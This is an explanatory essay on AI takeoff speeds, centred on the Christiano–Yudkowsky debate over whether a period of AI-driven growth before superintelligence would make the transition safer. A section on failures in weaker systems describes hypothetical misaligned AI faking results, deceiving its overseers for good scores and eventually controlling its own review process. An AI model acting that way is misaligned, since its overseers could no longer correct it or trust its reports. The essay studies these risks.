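# Would a period of moderate AI-driven growth before superintelligence make the transition safer?

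## What a moderate-growth period before superintelligence would be

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work, from physics to running a company. Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects on the world to superintelligence. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about how takeoff would go. Some think the economy will look fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence appears. Others think that weaker but still very capable systems will speed up growth for some years first, making the world much richer and stranger before superintelligence arrives. The run-up is this period of AI-driven growth, well above today's rate.

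Many people who expect a period of moderate growth before superintelligence find the prospect reassuring. They think a society that has lived with powerful AI for several years will have seen some of the failures and built some of the defences before the most dangerous systems exist. Whether they are right depends partly on what exactly this period would be, and its usual name, "slow takeoff", has caused much confusion.

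### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Christiano

The debate began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each invention makes the next one possible and no single moment counts as the change. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. They debated live in June 2011, according to the page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later argument took place.

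Hanson's version relied on the idea that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which came to seem less likely as machine learning advanced. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend), restated the gradual view without that idea. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anybody builds a world-changing AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that also changes the world. In 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the post passage by passage, and the two men debated for some hours in a chat channel. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarised the exchange in 2022 in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which also records that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

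### The definition and its arithmetic

Christiano's post replaced the vague contrast between slow and fast takeoff with a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy, doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

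Doubling times translate directly into growth rates. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The top row is roughly where the world is now. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects growth of 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. Four years at such rates would increase output by 13 or 14 percent. Christiano's test requires a 100 percent increase over four years, or an average of 19 percent a year, and the world economy has never grown that fast in even one year. Growth in the run-up would therefore be "moderate" only compared with what would follow.

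An illustration helps; the numbers are simple arithmetic and nobody's forecast. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before: four years, then two, then one. The four-year doubling starts in year 0 and ends in year 4. The two-year doubling ends in year 6, and the one-year doubling starts there. Six years have passed and output has quadrupled before the economy enters its first one-year doubling. That is a clear pass on Christiano's test, and six years is about the amount of time that people have in mind when they say a run-up would let society prepare. (The pattern cannot go on for ever. Continued halving would squeeze infinitely many doublings into eight years, so something has to break it.)

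The four-year interval has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, since any four years that contain a one-year doubling also contain a doubling. If growth only ever accelerates, the fastest earlier doubling is the one that ends just as the one-year doubling begins, so a takeoff fails the test only if that earlier doubling took more than four years. For that to happen, growth, counted in doublings per year, would have to speed up more than fourfold from one doubling of output to the next.

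A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition can still follow a short run-up of unusually high growth. Suppose an economy grows by 3, 5, 10 and 30 percent in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output rises by about 55 percent over the first four years, well short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though growth in the fourth year is far above normal. An estimate of preparation time should therefore consider the length of the run-up as well as whether the takeoff counts as fast or slow.

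AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of gross world product for any doubling in n years that had no earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years before, and it most likely did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't count as a case, because a slower doubling came first. The lack of any case in the last five thousand years favours Christiano, but by less than it might seem to, because estimates of Stone Age output are very rough and the arrival of farming is exactly the sort of transition to which people compare advanced AI.

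Christiano has since become less sure that total output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, he uses a toy model in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples each year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101. The economy therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This makes tripling the boundary for AI growth that meets the condition. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would start when AI output was only 12.5, after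 four years in which the whole economy had grown by an eighth.

Christiano guessed that AI's economic output was already growing faster than threefold a year. He thought several things could counteract this, above all that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. He raised his odds of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30 percent to 40–50 percent. Nearly all of that probability is for worlds close to the boundary of the definition, and he put much more abrupt scenarios below 10 percent. People living in a world near the boundary would find it hard to tell whether it had narrowly met the definition or narrowly missed it.

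### Larger effects, sooner

A slow takeoff gives AI more influence on the world before superintelligence than a fast one does, as Christiano noted at the start of his post. He and his opponents largely agree about what happens once superintelligence exists but disagree about the years before. On his view, AI that is "merely very powerful" might push growth to 50 percent a year, and still more powerful AI would push it to 100 percent some years later. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world already in upheaval, which most governments would have noticed long before. On the fast view, superintelligence could arrive in a world much like that of 2018, except that one group would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

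The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano as saying that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress "has probably exploded" by the time human-level AI exists. So a period of moderate growth would come before the explosive phase rather than replace it.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 to the word "sooner" because it presupposes an agreed date for the arrival of superintelligence, and that date is in dispute. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects of AI to come later on the calendar than he does, even if those effects come earlier relative to superintelligence. He is right that the comparison needs a fixed endpoint, but Christiano's claim holds once the date of superintelligence is fixed.

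### Four things that "slow" can mean

Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that "slow takeoff" misleads almost everyone who hears it for the first time, and had for years taken it to mean a takeoff that happens further in the future. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worried that the old terms would mislead policymakers. An older definition adds to the confusion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff lasts a few years, so it counts as moderate under Bostrom's definition.

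At least four separate claims travel under the word, and they can come apart.

It can mean that capability grows gradually, so that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor with slightly smaller effects. "Continuous progress" is a better name for this because it doesn't imply any particular speed. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI advances in small steps but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

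"Slow" can also mean that the economic effects grow gradually, which is what Christiano's definition measures. Gradual gains in capability don't guarantee this. Regulators may keep a useful system off the market, firms may need years to reorganise around it, or its developer may use it only in-house. In each case, capability rises steadily while output barely changes, and the economic effects then come all at once or never show up in measured growth.

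A third meaning, the one Raemon first heard, is that takeoff comes late. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter for newcomers, distinguishes timelines, which concern how long it takes to develop advanced AI, from takeoff speed, which concerns how quickly capability and impact grow from there. One person could expect nothing dramatic until 2060 and then a one-week takeoff, while another could expect the run-up to begin next year. Raemon even weakly suspects that smooth takeoffs come earlier on average, because in a smooth takeoff AI helps to build better AI throughout, not just near the end.

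Finally, people use "slow" for a world in which competitors stay close together and nobody gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. Continuous progress makes that more likely, because a rival six months behind has a system only somewhat worse than the leader's. How much worse depends on the pace of progress. Six months is about 2 percent of the time world output takes to double at 3 percent annual growth, but half of that time at 100 percent growth. If the leader's advantage scales with growth, a six-month lead that matters little today could matter a great deal late in the run-up to superintelligence.

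Most of the comfort people draw from "slow takeoff" depends on having visible growth, plenty of years, and a balance of power among rivals at the same time. Christiano's definition requires only a minimum amount of growth.

### The forecast and the evaluation

We should separate the forecast that there will be a run-up from the evaluation that a run-up would make the transition to superintelligence safer. People who accept the forecast tend to assume the evaluation too, but neither implies the other. Someone could expect a decade of spectacular growth and think that it will arm everybody and weaken human control. Someone else could think a run-up would help a great deal but not expect one to happen.

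Whether a slow takeoff would be safer is an open question, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes both advantages and drawbacks. There would be time to test systems slightly below human level and to get governments on board before the situation became desperate. But the outcome would also depend on ordinary political and economic competition among many parties, and no one could steer it. A fast takeoff would give hardly any warning, but whoever built the first system could, if wise enough, do everything right without needing anyone else's agreement.

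The evidence differs as well. If world output grew by 20 percent in 2029, the forecast would look very good, and the figure alone would tell nobody whether the growth had made them safer. To judge that, one has to know what the growth consists of and who controls it, and whether it comes before the danger or brings the danger with it. The disagreement turns on six questions:

- Would growth arrive before the danger does, given that world output is a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become?
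- Do richer societies run less existential risk, that is, less risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects?
- Can defences built with AI keep pace with the threats that AI creates?
- Do visible accidents and disruption lead institutions to act, and to act well?
- Does early profit from AI speed up the race to build more powerful systems?
- Does an economy run by AI become harder for people to take back?

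## Christiano's case that gradual progress reduces vulnerability

Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. Nearly all of it defends his forecast that takeoff will be gradual. People often cite it for the claim that a gradual takeoff would be safer, but he made most of that case piecemeal in interviews and comment threads, and with much less confidence. Every step of the safety case relies on the forecast, so the forecast has to come first.

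### Why a weaker version comes first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself, so somebody will manage it sooner. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, and would affect growth and military power nearly as much. If both premises are true, an AI short of superintelligence will transform the world before superintelligence exists.

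The claim about timing is hard to deny. Nearly everything depends on the claim about impact, since plenty of things are worthless when slightly incomplete. A bridge that stops a metre short of the far bank carries no traffic. Christiano relies here on the history of technology, in which he thinks the cruder version has usually had much of the effect of the finished one, and he concedes that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* supports him with a graph of British output, on which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve. (A national total can rise smoothly while individual inventions arrive in jumps, so the graph is better evidence about economies than about any one machine.)

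Christiano also argues from profit incentives. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and earn six months of enormous profits.

Christiano finds the comparison with chimpanzees hardest to dismiss. Their brains are much like ours, yet they have built nothing like a power station. If the last AI before human level were like a chimp, it would be nearly useless, and takeoff would be fast. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimps for usefulness. The ability to do science came as a by-product of selection for something else, so it could improve suddenly. AI developers will aim at usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks this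 argument explains away the best available precedent.

Christiano didn't expect a single trick to suddenly make a frontier AI system far more capable, because the leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that such jumps happen to individual projects all the time, as when a system starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. He reads AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, in the same way. In his view, computer Go advanced suddenly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and even that advance was worth only a few years of ordinary progress.

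Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people had spent only $100 billion in total on the relevant research and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He expected investment to reach the trillions well before superintelligence, mostly in the hope of future profit, and a field that has received that much money has few cheap discoveries left.

Christiano's forecast of gradual progress has an exception. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. Unused capability would have built up in the meantime (an overhang), and putting it to use would produce the jump. His forecast therefore assumes that people put each system to work roughly when it becomes useful.

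### How fast research goes when AI takes it over

Christiano thinks AI systems will begin to contribute more to AI research than people do while they are still improving at about the human pace. He disagrees with the most alarming accounts, in which this happens inside one laboratory at enormous speed and the world learns of it afterwards. An AI that can double its own abilities in ten seconds must have had predecessors that needed a month, and before those some that needed a year. A year is about the human pace, so AI would already have overtaken the researchers by then. He compares this to cultural evolution, which overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast.

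In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano gave rough numbers for how AI progress might accelerate. If human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year, then AI that matches those researchers is like a second team of the same size. The field then moves perhaps twice as fast, so the next doubling takes between six months and a year, and later doublings are quicker. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, he mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months.

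Those three doublings take 21 months and multiply productivity by eight. If the halving continued, all later doublings together would fit into the next three months. Most of the time therefore comes early, while the systems are still fairly close to human level. The people in charge would have far more time to react to the first doubling than to the fifth. Christiano's best guess was that progress would be somewhat slower.

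Christiano told Filan that the cost of getting a given piece of work out of an AI system halves roughly every year. In 2021 this hardly mattered to the economy, because doubling the number of neural networks for driving cars doesn't double the amount of transport. Once AI can replace workers and researchers, however, doubling the number of AI systems becomes more like doubling the number of people. He guessed that it would take about three years, and probably between one and five, to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance it would take only a month.

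Christiano sees AI-driven acceleration in growth as a return to an old pattern. The time human output takes to double fell from 10,000 years or more to about 20 years. He suggests the acceleration then stopped partly because richer people no longer had more children, so extra output stopped producing extra workers and inventors. With AI, extra output could again add workers and inventors, because the proceeds of growth can buy more AI. He called himself more a hobbyist than an expert on these questions.

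### A crowded world and the value of a lead

Christiano's safety argument is that a new superintelligence would emerge into the world in upheaval described in the 2018 post, where governments, companies and armies already had AI nearly as good. He made the point more sharply in the exchange with Yudkowsky, arguing that earlier systems could do practically the same things as any world-ending prototype. In his example, if the prototype could improve itself to superintelligence within a day, some system years earlier could have done so within a month, and would have taken off first.

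This removes the surprise, but the danger comes sooner, because the system that can take off in a month is dangerous too. So a world full of strong AI is safer only if much of that AI is well-behaved. Christiano accepts this, and told Filan that things turn out well only if some AI systems are looking out for human interests throughout the transition. He usually pictures failure as people gradually losing control in a world full of capable AI. Well-behaved AI would also have to compete successfully with the rest, and his "strategy-stealing" argument is a reason to hope it could.

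In the same 2018 post, Christiano allows that a 12-month lead in human-level AI might bring a decisive strategic advantage. But he thinks the world would have accelerated so much by then that gaining such a lead would be about as hard as developing airplanes 30 years before anyone else.

The arithmetic roughly supports Christiano's claim. Once output doubles every year, a 12-month lead spans as much growth as a 23-year lead does today, and is correspondingly harder to gain. He contrasts this slow takeoff, in which the systems 12 months behind a superintelligence are already formidable, with a fast takeoff, in which they could have barely affected the world. In the military version of the argument, anybody who could build an AI that conquers everyone could have been beaten to it by a rival who spent less money earlier, won a fairly large advantage, and used it "to take your stuff".

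This argument assumes that rivals exist and are close behind, and Christiano is less sure of that than his readers tend to be. Training large models has big economies of scale, so he could imagine a small number of very large firms doing most of it. He gave Filan the example of a $500 billion project at Google whose main task is to automate Google. Thieves who copied the technology would generally lag well behind. In that world, some of the protection comes from the firm's size, because a firm that makes up a noticeable share of the economy can't surprise its own government, which will regard it as a strategic asset. This is less reassuring to people in other countries, or to anyone who worries about how the government will use the firm.

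### Failures in systems too weak to be fatal

If capability rises gradually, AI systems should misbehave in small ways before any of them can misbehave in large ones. Christiano developed this premise in the AXRP interview rather than in the 2018 post. He asked Filan to think of a misaligned AI as an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work, but occasionally fakes some numbers, tampers with the evidence about their performance, or steals money to pay a contractor to do their job. Their employers catch some of this and learn from it without anyone having died.

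The standard objection is that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it could win, so its overseers would see only good behaviour. Christiano doubts that every misaligned system would be so patient. Some might cheat early for a small reward, like an employee who embezzles enough to buy a Caribbean island instead of plotting for decades to run the company. He was not persuaded by arguments that people would see no warning signs. He also suggested that the lack of feedback in the fastest scenarios may matter more than the size of the self-improving system. If he is right, the chance to study real failures matters more than the balance of power among rivals.

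But Christiano also described how people could see the failures and draw the wrong lesson. Suppose developers score an AI once a week, and it learns to get high scores by deceiving them about what happened that week. When they find out the following week, they retrain it so that its score also depends on whether anything looks suspicious over the next month, and the cheating stops. The next time it cheats, lengthening the period works again. Each fix deals with every failure observed so far, but the system still acts to get good reviews and behaves well only as far ahead as its overseers can check. The only failure this remedy can't correct is AI systems taking permanent control of the review process.

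So early failures help only if developers can tell whether they have repaired the underlying fault or only patched a symptom. Christiano thought that would be hard, and that a record of successful patches would make it harder, because any remaining danger would be of a kind nobody had yet seen. A manager who had fixed every problem for five years would have a decent argument for carrying on. A longer period before superintelligence gives developers more chances to notice the underlying fault, but also more time to build up that record.

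### More hands for safety research, and the will to use them

A run-up might also supply much of the labour for alignment research. Christiano asked Filan to imagine that most alignment work happens in the giant projects of the final years, and that AIs do almost all of it before the end. He said that the world may be only a short time away from changing monthly, but that this time would be long from the AI systems' point of view because they would do so much thinking in it. On this account, a three-year run-up could contain decades' worth of research.

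The period of AI-driven growth would contain decades' worth of capabilities research as well as safety research. If AI speeds up both eightfold, safety researchers are no closer to keeping up than they were before. They get closer only if developers give safety a larger share of the AI labour, or if AI turns out to be better at safety research than at capabilities research. Christiano called the effectiveness of this safety effort one of the key questions, and he expected institutional problems and difficulty scaling the work up quickly. The research would also be hard to trust, because the systems doing it are the ones whose alignment is in doubt. In one of his bad outcomes, people can check on AI only by asking other AIs that also act only to get good reviews.

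In *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, Christiano said there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail because people did a poor job in the crucial period, even though the problem wasn't extremely hard. He therefore wanted strong teams to practise on the best current models, so that they would know what the work involves when it becomes urgent.

Everything so far assumes that people will care enough to act, and the evidence for that comes mainly from 2019. Bergal (2019), who summarised an interview with Christiano for AI Impacts, reports his view that the good evidence for pessimism isn't available yet, so people's lack of worry now doesn't show that they will be unworried when human-level AI is near. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) also lists several "saving throws", or further chances to recover after something has gone wrong, among his reasons for optimism.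 A gradual takeoff strengthens his point about worry by putting some years between when the effects of AI become obvious and when it is too late to act.

In 2021 Christiano called the response to Covid "par for the course" and said it had made him significantly more pessimistic. He had thought there was a moderate chance that people would show some exceptional competence once a problem was imposing massive economic costs and had everyone's attention. The pandemic met both conditions, but people didn't show that competence. He came to think it more likely that AI would go wrong slowly, with everyone watching and yelling, and he also raised his estimate of the total risk.

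He gave Filan another reason to doubt that concern would turn into useful action. With some dangers, campaigners can at least name the measure they want. But if nobody knows how to fix alignment, they can only ask companies to give up valuable products because of a risk to the system as a whole, and each company will answer that a less careful one would take its place.

### His own odds and doubts

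Christiano has never presented a gradual takeoff as close to certain. His estimates of the chance of a fast takeoff have ranged from 25 percent in 2021, through about 30 percent, to 40–50 percent in his later comment. In the 2021 question session, he also put rough numbers on several ways in which harm or a seizure of power might come before AI speeds up growth, but he warned that he had made all the numbers up on the spot.

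| Possibility | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| World output starts a one-year doubling before it has finished a four-year doubling | 25% |
| AI lets a small group take over the world before it meaningfully speeds up growth | 10% |
| AI and other advances let many people make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up | 5% |
| The leading projects keep AI out of the wider economy and stay ahead anyway | 5% |
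| At some point before growth speeds up, AI does more harm than good to the beliefs of the people who matter most | 50% |

The last figure is by far the largest, and it affects the whole safety case because if AI-made propaganda misleads officials and company directors early in the run-up, they will be worse at judging what happens later. Christiano added that the probability is lower if the damage has to be large or last for the whole period. He didn't think the point of no return was very likely to come before a significant acceleration of growth, on any reasonable definition.

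In the same session, he said he had become more open to abrupt growth. He had expected each doubling of output to be about twice as fast as the one before, and he now gave more weight to it being four to eight times as fast. He based this mostly on trends outside AI. If solar panels, robotics and software kept improving at current rates without hitting diminishing returns, those trends alone would imply a takeoff faster than the Industrial Revolution. His definition of a slow takeoff excludes speed-ups of more than fourfold, so most of that four-to-eightfold range falls outside it.

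Christiano himself seems to expect a smaller safety benefit from gradual progress than people who cite him tend to assume. After explaining to Filan why he expected a large and visible AI industry instead of a sudden event in a basement, he said that the story was "still pretty scary" and that he didn't know whether it changed his level of fear very much. He thought the most important consequence for alignment was the huge number of AI workers, but he wasn't sure that even this made him much more optimistic. In the same interview he guessed that misalignment makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which would make it one of the worst problems there are.

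In an earlier conversation, Christiano said that faster AI progress may leave society less prepared, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was looking into risks from AI. He thought other considerations offset this, such as the help that AI could give against other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the net effect. This concern is compatible with his case for gradual takeoff, because it is about how soon advanced AI arrives rather than how smoothly. But a gradual run-up could also affect timing. If its profits brought superintelligence forward by ten years, the warning it provided would have to be weighed against ten lost years of preparation.

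### Which premises need growth

Much of the safety case doesn't depend on economic growth being faster than today's. People can learn from early failures only if capability rises gradually and someone is using or testing the weaker systems. A laboratory could catch an AI faking its results even in a year when world output grew by 3 percent. Using AI labour for safety research requires only systems that can do the research, and developers might have those in-house well before any effect shows up in gross world product. The argument about leads depends on rivals having systems nearly as good as the leader's, which is more likely if capability rises gradually but isn't guaranteed by economic growth. The comparison with airplanes does depend on faster growth, because it assumes that the whole world has sped up.

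Gradual gains in capability aren't enough to fill the world with strong AI, because people must also put it to work. Wide use would normally raise output, so growth is a fair sign of it, although an army could deploy a great deal of AI without much effect on the growth figures. The premise that the public will take AI seriously depends most directly on growth. Christiano expects people to act because the effects will be large and obvious, and an economy growing by 20 percent a year would be more obvious to most people than anything a laboratory could report. Covid shook his confidence in this premise. Growth also matters indirectly to the forecast, because the trillions in investment that are supposed to leave few large gains unclaimed have to come from revenue or from investors who expect it.

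## Yudkowsky's case that a growth period is unlikely and would not help

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a period of faster growth before superintelligence. Working through Christiano's essay in September 2021, he gave his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (Christiano pointed out that world growth was nearer 3 or 4 percent.) Elsewhere in their exchange, Yudkowsky supposed for the sake of argument that growth would speed up first. In his scenario, somebody uses a language model to flood Twitter with persuasive posts, voters in a few rich countries accept open borders and new housing, and world output doubles in four years, but somebody then builds an AI that kills everyone anyway.

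Yudkowsky predicts that a period of moderate growth before superintelligence is unlikely, and he separately claims that such a period would not help. A decade of 15 percent growth would refute the prediction, but it would not show whether people had learned anything in that decade that could keep them alive afterwards.

### Why output would stay on trend

Yudkowsky thinks regulation and government policy hold the economy back, rather than a shortage of cleverness. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He also thinks regulation accounts for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology. Flawless machine translation could come years before general AI and still leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most of them have nothing to do with language.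 He thinks governments could raise output enormously today by opening borders and letting people build houses, but choose not to. In his bleakest example, a company could use the technology behind its world-ending AI to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before the car was approved for sale.

Yudkowsky concludes that only an AI able to get around governments could double world output in four years. He thinks an AI that powerful would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone if its goals were wrong. If he is right, there would be no period like the one Christiano describes, in which "merely very powerful" systems transform the economy for some years before anything lethal exists.

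Christiano answered that AI could help people make more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He said some places would refuse to build them, but the whole world was unlikely to. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries tend to all make the same regulatory mistakes.

Christiano's argument needs only a few permissive countries, but they would have to grow very fast. Suppose that countries with a fifth of world output allow everything and the rest keep growing at 3 percent a year. For world output to double in four years, the permissive countries would have to grow by about 53 percent a year. Regulation is therefore a serious objection to a four-year doubling of *world* output, even if it holds back growth only in most places. It is a much weaker objection to a large and visible AI boom in the industries where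 building is legal.

### Gradual causes and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI will come first, but he denies that its effects must be nearly as large. His standard example is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. An hour before it did so, the pile was almost critical but useless as a source of power.

The behavior of a nuclear pile depends on its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. After *n* rounds, one fission has led to *k* to the power *n*. If a pile starts with a million fissions and runs for 10,000 rounds, about 45 are left when *k* is 0.999, and there are about 22 billion when *k* is 1.001. The physics is continuous, yet a 0.2 percent change in *k* decides whether the reaction dies out or explodes.

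Yudkowsky thinks that self-improving AI could behave in the same way. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, progress eventually stops, but if it leads to slightly more than one, progress compounds. He says an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but perhaps only a month or an hour before.

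The analogy supports Yudkowsky's claim of a threshold better than his claim about speed. At a *k* of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double. Each round in a nuclear pile takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a round took an hour, doubling would take about a month, and if it took a day, nearly two years. A round of AI research includes experiments and training runs, some of which take months. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires these rounds to become very short, in addition to a threshold, and nuclear physics doesn't show whether they will.

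Christiano also doesn't believe there is a threshold at which self-improvement begins, because he treats researchers and their AI tools as one system that is already improving itself. He expects AI to be improving at about the researchers' own pace when it overtakes them, so the next doubling would take about a year, not a few weeks. He told Yudkowsky that the threshold models were "bonkers" and that he would love to bet against them.

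### Chimpanzees with spaceships

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence for abrupt effects is the human species. He agrees with Christiano that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness and that the path of AI should therefore look "at least somewhat different", but he doesn't accept that this lets Christiano set the example aside.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that natural selection adds genes slowly and only a few at a time. Humans and chimpanzees differ by fairly few genes, yet humans can do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of our ancestors practised. He infers that some small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring a great many abilities at once. He notes that no ape drives a car with ten times the human accident rate, and no chimpanzees have built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He takes the existence of such an addition to be a fact about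 what kinds of mind are possible, true whatever the builder is trying to achieve.

Yudkowsky conceded that current AI might take another route. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections, had given systems like GPT-3 wide but shallow abilities. He thought it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general while still weaker than people. But Christiano's forecast also requires a kind of AI that is general enough to double the world economy, not dangerous however far anyone scales it up, and available at least four years before the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky asked why nobody would give the weak general system a hundred times more computing power.

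Christiano replied that by that stage he expects the leading projects to be spending so much already that nobody can suddenly spend a hundred times more. He also pressed Yudkowsky for smaller cases, arguing that if small changes in design often bring huge changes in effect, some commercial applications of AI ought to jump from worthless to enormously valuable well before the end. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years with no sign of the "core of generality" that he thinks humans have.

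In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier points out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, instead cites Go in *The Problem* (2025), an essay for newcomers. It says that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. A critic in the comments called this cherry-picking, because it counts only the time after programs reached professional level. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human level to far above it, and AI had not yet far surpassed people at mathematics or writing code when the critic wrote.

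### A prototype off the main path

Even if AI as a whole attracts huge sums, the decisive system might come from a part of the field that gets little funding. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a negligible part of what the world then spent on vehicles. Companies were investing billions in better software when a team of about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, and no other group of that size was trying to build anything like it. Yudkowsky uses the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something that people could find out but few know. On his reading, Christiano's forecast allows no important secrets on the way to general AI, since it requires somebody to invest a hundred million dollars in the crucial method before anybody else invests a billion. Yudkowsky grants that general AI might happen to come from the methods that attract the most investment, but he doesn't think technology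 usually develops that way.

Christiano found it hard to imagine a technique that greatly helps general problem-solving but helps with none of the things people already pay AI to do. He added that if a world-ending system can appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky can answer this because he thinks regulation would keep the prototype off the market. His two arguments then depend on each other, because without the claim about regulation, the claim about prototypes would imply predictions about revenue that anyone could check.

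Events since 2021 have partly supported both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano described hundreds of billions of dollars going into automating AI research, a scramble for chips, and soaring valuations funding it all. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and the investment boom has since looked much more like Christiano's description. But Yudkowsky also asked how the chip maker Nvidia could keep charging what Christiano put at a tenfold markup in a supposedly competitive industry. Christiano predicted that the markup wouldn't last. Nvidia instead stayed dominant while the market grew many times over, so a company can keep a large lead despite heavy investment in competing with it. No amount of investment rules out a prototype developed outside the mainstream, either.

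### The bet they could not settle

Christiano wanted a bet so that neither man could later claim that history had proved him right. They considered betting on the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano expected it to rise quickly to under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was half willing to take "literally anything else but that", but they couldn't agree on terms. Neither would be surprised if Codex stagnated. Competition might keep its earnings far below its value, and slow adoption by programmers might make revenue grow smoothly even if the model's ability had jumped.

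A more basic obstacle was that both men expect fairly ordinary years in the near future. Yudkowsky's forecast differs mainly in what happens at the very end, so, as Christiano put it, Yudkowsky wouldn't get to win until doom.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreeing on a test when they discussed a year of 10 percent world growth. Christiano thought such a year very likely, though it might come too late to be helpful as a test. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that if the growth clearly came from AI becoming ubiquitous, he would feel fairly good about agreeing that it looked like the beginning of "Paul's Prophecy", his name for Christiano's forecast. This was a limited concession, because he said such a year was compatible with his own model, and 10 percent is only about half the rate that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. They stopped for the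 night without finalising anything.

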